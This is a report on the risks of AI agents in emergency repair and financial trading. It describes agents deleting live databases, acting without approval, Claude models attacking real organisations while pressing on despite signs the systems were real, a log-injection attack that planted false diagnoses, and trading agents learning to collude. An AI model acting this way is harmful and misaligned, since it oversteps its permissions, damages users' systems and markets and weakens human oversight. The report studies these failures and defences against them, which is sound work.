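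This is a forecast, and the Kiro outage is only a partial example of it. Still, agents in Incident-Arena that kept making changes after a full repair passed less often than those that stopped. A bad repair could start with a wrong diagnosis. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds that models are excellent at reading logs but still prone to mistake correlation for causation. For example, if a service slows down just after an update, an agent might remove the update when the real cause was a surge of visitors.

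Companies can prepare for Hochstein's scenario fairly cheaply. Whoever takes over should be able to withdraw all the agent's permissions at once and see a list of what it changed. The systems themselves should generate that list, since the agent's own report may be wrong.

Taking away an agent's power to act doesn't remove all the risk. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew it was a bot. The broad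 version of human-led response can fail in this way, when a person carries out the machine's mistake.

### Models that mistook the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet.

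Anthropic first explained the incidents as something close to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When it studied the incidents more closely, it found that the models had shown poor judgement by giving too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real and by pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

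The researchers tested this by rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but did so less well in the middle of a long task that it would have had to give up.

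The other models behaved differently. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake. But when the researchers reran it, it usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

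An emergency responder often starts with a wrong description of the situation. An alert may mislabel an administrator's update as an attack, or a ticket may mislabel a live server as a test copy. The responder has to notice evidence that doesn't fit and adjust the response. An agent that explained away that evidence might isolate healthy computers for hours or treat a real intrusion as a drill. A trading agent told it was in test mode might keep sending orders after the exchange's replies showed that real money was changing hands.

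The experiment with separate copies suggests that, before a serious step, software could show the raw evidence to a fresh copy of the model without the task's history, and pause if the copy interprets the evidence differently from the agent. Anthropic didn't test this as a safeguard for responders, and a fresh copy would lack context that might matter. But a check based on the agent's own explanation would be worse. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

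These models had orders to attack, and they ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would misjudge its surroundings. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the situation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict behaviour in real systems.

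### Planting evidence for the agent to find

An agent that repairs a service reads its logs, which include some content from outsiders. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an attacker could use that content to control the repair. The attacker, who had no inside access and no knowledge of the agent, planted a false explanation of a fault and a remedy that would weaken the system's security.

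The researchers used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They combined these with two kinds of agent, two models and three harmful remedies, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack counted as a success if the agent settled on the remedy the attacker wanted. It succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the more advanced GPT-4.1.

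Pasquini and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, planting ten standard texts instructing a model to drop its task and follow new orders. None of them worked, and in more than half of those trials the agent recognised the text as malicious. False evidence is harder to resist because it offers the cause and remedy the agent is already looking for, so the agent can accept it without abandoning its task.

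The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A person asked to approve the repair would see a diagnosis that fitted the system and might well agree, though the study didn't test how often people would.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. The applications also had no real fault, whereas in most actual emergencies the model could find a true explanation as well as the false one. But an attacker who fails once can try again, and one success may be enough.

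Attackers can fool simpler automation too, as the SANS Institute paper on Microsoft's automatic containment warned. But a fixed rule can trigger only the action written into it, while an attacker who fools a flexible agent may get it to take any action its permissions allow.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on most log entries following a fixed form. Before the company starts using the agent, the tool identifies which parts of each entry an outsider can fill in. It then replaces those parts with neutral labels, such as a numbered user, before the agent reads the entry. People can still read the originals. When the researchers repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

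The defence can fail if the setup misses an entry or if a log has no regular format. It also doesn't help against an attacker who has already taken over one of the agent's tools, or who takes over an AI tool directly, as happened at Binance.

Breaches pose a further difficulty. Pasquini and colleagues found that an agent repairing an ordinary fault rarely needs the text that outsiders supply, but someone investigating an intrusion often does, because the attacker's commands are the evidence. The investigators at Hugging Face had to give their models this material. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents as well, but they tested the defence only in ordinary operations. A security team might have to use one agent to read the attacker's text and another, which never sees that text, to take the actions. Even then, the first agent's summary could pass the false explanation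 to the second.

### A false tweet and a falling market

In a market, an attacker can plant false evidence by publishing false news. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a major news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. US share prices fell about 1% within minutes, and Reuters estimated that S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

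The hackers didn't need access to any trading firm. Some firms used programs that traded on news headlines, and the speed of the fall suggests that these programs did some of the selling, though people were watching Twitter too. The index soon recovered, but anyone who sold at the bottom had to pay more to buy back in.

An AI agent might have done better than a program that looked for words like "explosion", because within seconds it could have seen that no other news agency was reporting an attack. But checking takes time, and the first to sell get the best prices, so a fund might prefer an agent that sells before checking. Attackers can also fake more than one source. In May 2023 several accounts shared what was probably an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and US shares dipped briefly before officials denied there had been an explosion.

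A defence like AIOpsShield would be useless here. Outsiders can fill in only a few parts of a log entry, but they write all of a news report, so removing their text would leave the agent with nothing to read. A fund could instead let its agent sell only a small amount until a second, independent source confirms the news. This would limit the damage from a false report, but when the report is true, the fund would sell the rest later and at a lower price.

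### The CrowdStrike outage, without an AI agent

Ordinary software has caused far more damage than any of these agents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file meant to help its software detect new kinds of attack. An error in the file made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

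CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

CrowdStrike caused the outage by sending a faulty file to all its customers at once, through software that had deep access to every machine it ran on. No AI agent made any of the decisions involved. The company released full versions of its software in stages, but not these files, which were meant to reach customers quickly because attacks change quickly. The outage was therefore partly a result of the need for fast defence. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

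In 2024 hardly any agent had enough access to disable millions of machines, so the lack of an agent failure on that scale doesn't show that agents are safer. A company that gave an agent the same access as CrowdStrike's software would keep the existing risk and add the risk of the agent's own mistakes. Releasing changes in stages also protects less against an agent's mistakes than against a faulty file. A faulty file crashes the first thousand machines in the same way as the rest, so an early test reveals the problem, but an agent might treat the first thousand correctly and misjudge the next one.

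In November 2026, people rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found caused six days of outages at Microsoft 365, several US banks, the US aviation regulator, the National Security Agency and elsewhere. Most of the outages came from system upgrades that went wrong, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. AI tools now find flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier.

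In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency. ITPro's *Analysts dispel 'conspiracy theories' surrounding recent tech outages* reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester saw ordinary failures in very complex systems. Neither account describes an agent installing a patch on its own. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that a person approving a patch sees the recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. An agent that installed patches itself would also need to know about those systems.

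### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

We can't calculate how often agents fail because there is no public count of the tasks they have attempted on live systems. Three deletions in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but three in ten million might be a lower rate than people achieve.

The count of failures is unreliable too. The PocketOS deletion is public because Crane wrote about it, and the Kiro outage is public because employees talked to a newspaper. Other companies may not have disclosed their failures. Lists of incidents can also make a failure look worse than it was. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a list with summaries written by AI, and two of its entries describe data loss without reflecting the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, though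 Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss, though Railway recovered the data.

Even with a full count of incidents, the rate depends heavily on what we count as an attempt. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. But few of those tests can have combined wrong instructions with open internet access as the three incidents did. When Anthropic recreated that situation, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time. Emergencies are unusual situations, so the higher figure may be the better warning, even though it comes from a simulation of a different task.

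We would also need to know how often people make mistakes doing the same work, as the post on Railway's forum suggests. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon's claim would be more persuasive with error rates for work done with and without AI tools, on tasks of similar difficulty.

A company can measure how often its own agent fails by recording every action it takes, including the harmless ones, but it takes many successes to rule out a rare disaster. Statisticians commonly estimate that after n independent attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. An agent that isolates the right laptop 300 times in a row could still be wrong about once in a hundred attempts, which may be good enough for laptops. But the company would need about 30,000 attempts without a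 mistake to show that an agent shuts down the wrong payment system less than once in 10,000 attempts, and it won't have that many emergencies.

### Which failures narrower permissions would have prevented

| Failure | What made the damage possible | Would narrower permissions have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could change the live database | Yes, by limiting it to a development copy |
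| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent had an operator's permissions | Yes, by withholding the power to delete a live system |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent found a token with access to the whole account | Yes, if the token had covered only staging |
| Anthropic's test incidents | The models could reach the internet | Yes, by closing the connection |
| False evidence in logs | The agent could change software and settings | Partly, because repairs often need this power |
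| Bad advice at Meta | A person carried it out | No, the agent changed nothing except by posting its answer |
| False tweet, April 2013 | Programs and people could sell shares | No, but a cap on sales would have reduced the damage |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One file reached every customer at once | Partly, though releasing it in stages would have helped more |

In the first three cases the agents didn't need the permissions they misused. An agent writing code can work on a copy of the database, and one managing a test environment never needs access to the live one. It is harder to limit an agent that responds to breaches, because if it can isolate any infected laptop, it can also isolate any healthy one. Its permissions have to cover many machines, so the company has to restrict them in other ways.

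An agent's permissions can start by excluding actions that can't be undone. Hardly any breach requires someone to permanently delete a database and its backups in the first ten minutes. If every deletion waits 48 hours, as Railway's now do, an agent that deletes something by mistake interrupts service but doesn't destroy the data.

The limits also have to cover keys the agent might find. When critics said PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. This is a particular danger in breach response, because an agent that searches computers for traces of an intruder will probably find passwords and tokens, and it may have to examine some of them to learn what the intruder could have stolen. The company can reduce the risk by using tokens that expire quickly or work only from certain machines.

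The limits that failed at Replit and PocketOS were mostly written instructions, and no technical barrier stood between the agent and the live data. Both cases are strong evidence against relying on instructions, but neither tested whether properly enforced permissions hold. OpenAI's agents got past working defences on their way into Hugging Face, so enforced limits can also fail, at least against very capable models that are trying to get past them.

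A trading agent needs permission to sell to do its job. A cap on sales would have limited each fund's losses after the false tweet about an attack on the White House, but it would also have restricted the fund's selling if the attack had been real.

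## Whether many AI agents acting at once would deepen a crash

The programs that sold shares after the false tweet in 2013 may each have done what their owners wanted, but together they pushed prices down for everyone else. An AI agent can likewise protect its own firm and harm the market, so making each agent more accurate won't necessarily make a crash less likely. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every agent worked as intended.

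### Run or stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models many investors deciding at the same moment whether to run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. If only a few run, the financial system survives and staying pays, but if too many run, the system fails and those who stayed take a loss. Each investor has to choose without knowing what the others will do.

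In an invented example, a fund that stays gains 1 if the others stay and loses 4 if they run. A fund that runs loses 1 either way, because a hurried sale gets a poor price. If q is the chance that the others run, staying is worth 1 × (1 − q) − 4 × q, or 1 − 5q, on average. This is worse than −1 once q passes 40%. A fund can therefore be right to sell even if it thinks a run probably won't happen.

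We can compare two groups of ten funds. In one group, the funds use different methods, and their estimates of q are evenly spread from 3% to 57%. In the other, all ten use the same agent and data, so they share an estimate of 30%. Then bad news adds 12 percentage points to every estimate.

| | Ten funds with different estimates | Ten funds with one shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before the news | 30% | 30% |
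| Funds that run before the news | 3 | 0 |
| Average estimate after the news | 42% | 42% |
| Funds that run after the news | 5 | 10 |

The shared agent makes the market calmer until the news arrives, and then everyone leaves the market at once. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI more generally to have this effect, making daily price swings smaller and extreme ones worse.

The group with different estimates is also at risk, because the five funds that stayed may change their minds when they see the other five leave. But this takes time, so an exchange can pause trading and a central bank can lend before the rest leave, which they can't do when all ten funds run at once.

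Agents that know they share a model might move even more abruptly. An agent whose estimate has just reached 42% can work out that the others have reached 42% too and are about to run, so its estimate jumps to nearly 100%.

The 40% threshold depends on how much a fund could lose in a run. A fund that has borrowed heavily might lose 9 instead of 4, and it should leave once q passes 20%. If the central bank's emergency lending limited the loss to 2, the threshold would rise to about 67%. Danielsson and Uthemann propose automatic lending for this reason. A person asked to approve a fund's sale would face the same payoffs as the agent, so human approval at each firm might slow a run but wouldn't remove the reason for it.

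Many agents acting at once would rarely make a breach worse, except perhaps when many companies share a supplier. If agents at fifty banks all suspected that a payment processor had been hacked and disconnected from it within a minute, the processor would stop working even if no one had hacked it.

### What AI changes in the model

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI affects runs in three ways: through more accurate information, shared information and speed. The same invented payoffs can illustrate all three.

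In the model, an undecided investor considers every size of run, from nobody to everybody, equally likely. With the payoffs above, the investor runs if the chance of failure is more than 40%. Systems that can't survive losing 60% of their investors therefore fail, and stronger ones survive.

More accurate information doesn't move this borderline, but it makes runs all or nothing. Suppose a system could survive losing 62% of its investors, and each investor's estimate of that figure can be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with every error equally likely. About half of them run, though the system survives. If AI reduces the largest error to one point, nobody runs. But if the system could survive losing only 58%, about 70% run with the rough estimates and everybody runs with the accurate ones.

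Information that everyone shares can be more dangerous. If investors give enough weight to a public signal, the same system can end with everyone staying or everyone running, and the signal can determine which. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could then start a real crisis.

Speed does move the borderline. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that people who try to run succeed with probability p, while AI agents always succeed. The borderline is then:

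θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

- θ* is the share of investors that the borderline system can survive losing
- μ is the share of investors that are AI agents
- c is how much worse off than a runner an investor is if it stays and the system fails
- b is the difference between staying in a system that survives and staying in one that fails

In the example, c is 3 and b is 5, so c ÷ b is 60%. The table shows how the borderline changes as AI agents replace people.

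| Share of investors that are AI agents | Borderline if people succeed 60% of the time | Borderline if people succeed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 57% |
| Half | 48% | 58.5% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

In the middle column, a system that could survive losing 45% of its investors is safe when all of them are people but fails when half are AI agents. When all are people, too few get out in time to bring it down.

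In the right-hand column, AI makes little difference because people already get out nearly as reliably as AI agents do. That column probably fits share trading better, since ordinary algorithms have long made it fast. The middle column may be closer to decisions about funding a bank, which people often still discuss before they act. If so, the speed of AI agents would matter more in a bank run than in a stock market crash.

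The model also leaves out the buyers who can stop a crash. In the model, a runner gets the same payoff however many others run, but in a real market each sale lowers the price until someone finds it cheap enough to buy. The recovery from the 2010 flash crash depended on such buyers. The model therefore explains how AI agents could deepen a crash, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would.

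Danielsson and Uthemann think the high-frequency traders of 2010 are an imperfect guide to what AI agents might do. Those traders' programs usually traded one security or a few closely related ones, and had narrow goals. An AI agent can trade in many markets, adapt to what other programs do and learn to exploit their weaknesses. It might also anticipate a trading halt and move its selling to a market that is still open.

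### Why different firms' agents might agree

Two banks can reach the same decision even if they buy different agents. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that many firms buy their data from the same few companies, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and that regulation requires them to collect much of the same information. Firms may also choose similar models independently because those models work well.

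Cost also makes firms' AI agents more alike. The largest banks can afford to build their own systems, but medium-sized ones may have to buy from a few vendors. Hundreds of firms in a market might then have only a handful of different ways of deciding when to sell.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question at different times. This should keep copies of a model from all acting alike, but it may not prevent a crash. If each of a thousand copies has a 70% chance of selling, about 700 will sell. Randomness helps much more when that chance is close to 50%.

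Firms also give their agents different jobs. A pension fund that won't need its money for 20 years has less reason to sell than a hedge fund that must repay a loan tomorrow, even if both use the same model. Their payoffs differ, so the same 42% estimate could lead the hedge fund to sell and the pension fund to buy. This difference would protect the market less if a crash became bad enough to threaten both funds.

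### Experiments with trading agents

Central banks have started to test these ideas in simulated markets. In a letter to Parliament published in April 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said the tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The Bank of England, the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, are working together on a simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which some portfolio managers are AI agents built on language models and others follow simple rules. Researchers will watch how the agents interpret information, divide their money among investments and respond to constraints over time, to find the conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

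The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* says the researchers will examine whether AI agents amplify market moves under stress, and test interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. The project was still under way in November 2026, so it doesn't yet provide evidence for either side.

The study will compare language-model agents with simple rules, so it can show whether the agents make a market more uniform than fixed-rule automation does, but not whether they herd more than people. Its results also may not apply to firms that trade within fractions of a second, because portfolio managers make decisions more slowly.

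Danielsson and Uthemann cite a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues on Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records the reward from each and gradually favours the best. Q-learning programs that set prices learned to keep them high without anyone instructing them to collude, using only the prices that all of them could see. The experiment simulated a market for goods, not a financial market, but it shows that programs can learn to coordinate from public data alone.

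*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper by the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, contains the most direct comparison of AI agents. It cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues, who found that Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

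If this holds in real markets, the kind of AI that firms choose could matter as much as how much they use. Project Logos tests language models, so a reassuring result from it would be weak evidence about traders built on Q-learning, which may be more likely to act together.

Brunnermeier also draws on work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji about AI traders that collude. Such traders could run a pump-and-dump scheme, pushing up a price and then selling to the investors who followed them. They could do this without communicating or even having an explicit plan to manipulate the market. Each could be too small for anyone to identify as the manipulator, but even small orders would move the price in a market with little trading.

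Collusion is a different danger from herding in a panic. A fund that runs is trying to avoid a loss, whereas colluding agents are trying to make a profit, and they may do so in calm markets. Collusion is connected to crashes because someone has to own the overpriced shares when the agents sell.

### Evidence that AI might herd less than people

In a Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee, AI models herded less than people in trading experiments, although other research points towards more herding. The models relied more on their own information and less on what other traders had done. People in a falling market often sell because others are selling, so replacing some of them with AI might remove one cause of crashes.

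Brunnermeier draws another reason for doubt from the board game Go. After AI programs surpassed the best human players, people who studied with them played more varied and creative moves. Investors might also use AI to find strategies nobody else has thought of. Unlike Go players, though, investors can lose money when many others make the same choice.

These findings may be compatible. Hansen and Lee looked at imitation, in which traders set aside what they know and follow the crowd. Agents can also sell together without imitating anyone, because they all trust the same data. An AI model that ignores the crowd and relies on its own information helps stabilise the market if that information differs from everyone else's, but not much if a thousand agents read the same news service.

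Whether an AI agent follows others also depends on the payoffs. A trader estimating what a share is worth can often ignore other traders, but a bank that lends to a shaky firm has to consider the other lenders, because their withdrawal may bankrupt the firm. An AI agent could therefore behave sensibly in both situations while herding less than a person when trading shares and pulling out faster than a person when lending.

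Danielsson and Uthemann's results fit this explanation because their model predicts both calmer ordinary days and more complete runs. The experiments also used different kinds of AI, and Anand's comparison suggests this difference alone could change the result. A useful next experiment would give language models and people the same run-or-stay payoffs, then vary how much of their information they share.

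### Keeping a separate market for people

Brunnermeier worries most that AI agents will understand people better than people understand the agents. The agents have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including central bankers' speeches, but nobody can fully translate an agent's reasons into human terms. In a crash, this could leave human traders unsure why a price is falling and unwilling to buy. In 2010, firms similarly stopped trading until they could find out whether the prices were real.

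The proposed remedy is to divide the market into two trading venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI traders malfunctioned, people could still trade in the slow venue. Using it in normal times would also keep human traders in practice, because a fallback that nobody uses would soon lose its experienced staff. Brunnermeier accepts that the division would make markets less efficient in normal times.

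Separate venues for people and AI would make it safer to switch off AI trading. Brunnermeier thinks a market-wide kill switch could otherwise be unworkable, since algorithms now provide most of the offers to buy and sell and people couldn't replace them quickly. Stopping the algorithms could also leave firms with half-finished trades and set off margin calls. If a human venue were already running, regulators could temporarily open it to essential trades from the AI venue.

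Circuit breakers might not be enough, even apart from the ordinary magnet effect, because agents could learn to trigger a halt on purpose to shut out competitors, or to take positions before a halt and profit when trading reopens. This is still speculation.

Traders in the human venue could see prices collapsing in the AI venue and would probably lower their own offers. If they didn't, anyone able to trade in both could buy in the cheaper venue and sell in the other until prices matched. Separating the venues might slow the spread of a panic without stopping it. It would also split up buyers and sellers, so each venue could have fewer of them when they were most needed.

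Brunnermeier also suggests requiring firms to use a variety of AI designs so that AI traders are less alike. This addresses the cause more directly than separate venues do. But regulators would have to decide what counts as a different design, and two different designs trained on the same data might still sell at the same moment. Brunnermeier presents all of this as preparation for an extreme scenario and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks.

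### The ESRB's advisers and Jonathan Hall

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its Advisory Scientific Committee published the report by Cecchetti and colleagues, which ranks by importance the features of AI that could worsen a crisis. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a small number of providers. The use of similar models, which can lead to herding, comes third, and speed comes fifth.

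Their remedies are mostly stronger versions of existing measures, such as improved circuit breakers, adjusted central bank lending, and new requirements for the capital and cash that financial firms hold. They would also label financial products that use AI, make AI providers and users bear some of the losses they cause, and give supervisors more staff and better computers.

In the run-or-stay example, more capital and cash would reduce what a fund loses by staying, which would raise the 40% threshold. This would work whether people or machines were running. Regulators also wouldn't have to understand the agents first, which is a practical advantage over Brunnermeier's proposals, although holding capital that sits idle most of the time costs firms money.

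Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has worried about trading agents for longer than most officials, and he examined them in a speech at the University of Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Kitco (2024), he used the term "deep trading agents" for AI strategies that run partly on their own and that traders only partly understand. He warned that such agents could make markets more efficient in good times but "increasingly brittle and highly correlated", as quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*.

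Hall wanted firms to test their agents extensively against one another before using them, and to train them to obey the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. The trading manager would be responsible for any harmful behaviour. Testing agents together could reveal a joint sell-off that no test of a single agent would show. But firms keep their strategies secret, so a firm can test against its own agents and imitations of its competitors' agents, though probably not against the real ones.

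In October 2025, however, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding might become one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in a speech, "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* (2026) lists as part of a workshop on quantitative finance. The risks Jakubowski reports from the speech, including collusion, are close to Hall's concerns in 2024, so it is better read as a renewed warning about what agents could do than as a report that they have started doing it.

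### How much trading firms use agents today

AI agents are already common in finance, but few have much freedom. Business Quarter gives figures from a survey the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. A firm can appear in more than one row.

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
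| To act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These are financial firms of all kinds, so the share among trading firms could differ. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Neither figure measures how many agents can place orders. More relevantly, Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work. The Financial Policy Committee also considers that firms have so far made limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system.

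In the earlier example with slow human investors, replacing 2% of them with AI agents would raise the borderline only from 36% to about 36.5%. But 2% of firms may control much more or much less than 2% of the money, so a few very large funds could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

Agents that only give advice could also deepen a crash if many managers approve the same recommendation to sell. The 80% figure may therefore be a better indicator of herding risk than the 2%, although the survey doesn't show how similar the agents' advice is.

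Bank customers may start using agents before trading firms let agents control large portfolios. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that ordinary customers' agents could speed up bank runs. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in a day when customers had to decide for themselves to move their money. Agents told to keep their owners' savings safe could all make that decision overnight.

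Some financial firms have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This might slow a run, but customers whose agents can't withdraw their money during a panic may well try to withdraw it themselves.

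## Whether human control works under time pressure

All three positions depend on people at some point, whether to lead the response, approve an action, or take over when an agent reaches its limit. Regulators have described in detail how staff at two large trading firms, Knight Capital and Citigroup, responded when fast software went wrong and they had only minutes to react. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both show how people act under such time pressure.

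### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it put new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code.

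When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

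Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old code too, which increased the losses. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first repair, and an AI agent might well have tried it.

Knight's team tried to repair the system when it should have contained the damage first. Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the trading even if nobody knew the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule.

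### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets.

The trader checked the order's value, but in only one field. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price. It displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

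At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that the software let users override. A second pop-up then gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
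| Limits that the trader couldn't override cancelled | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | $7 billion |
| Other automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

An index of large European companies outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). BaFin, Germany's regulator, fined a Citigroup company almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

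Citigroup attributed the matter to an individual error, Zawya reported. One person made the typing mistake, but the problems with the warnings were hardly limited to that person. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed one of these pop-ups and explained that traders saw them frequently. Two internal reviews that year found that managers in another part of the share-trading business weren't monitoring how often traders overrode warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily click through the pop-ups.

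Citigroup also had staff assigned to watch orders as they traded, as regulators require. The staff who usually did this were on leave that morning, and the desk covering for them received 284 alerts in six seconds and escalated none. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

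The trader had ignored hundreds of warnings but discovered the mistake at 9:07 after looking at a different system. The trader expected the desk to hold about $1.1 billion of shares, but the system showed that it was $800 million short and that the short position was growing fast. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

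In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plant operators, explained why such failures are likely. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest moments with less of the routine work that would prepare them.

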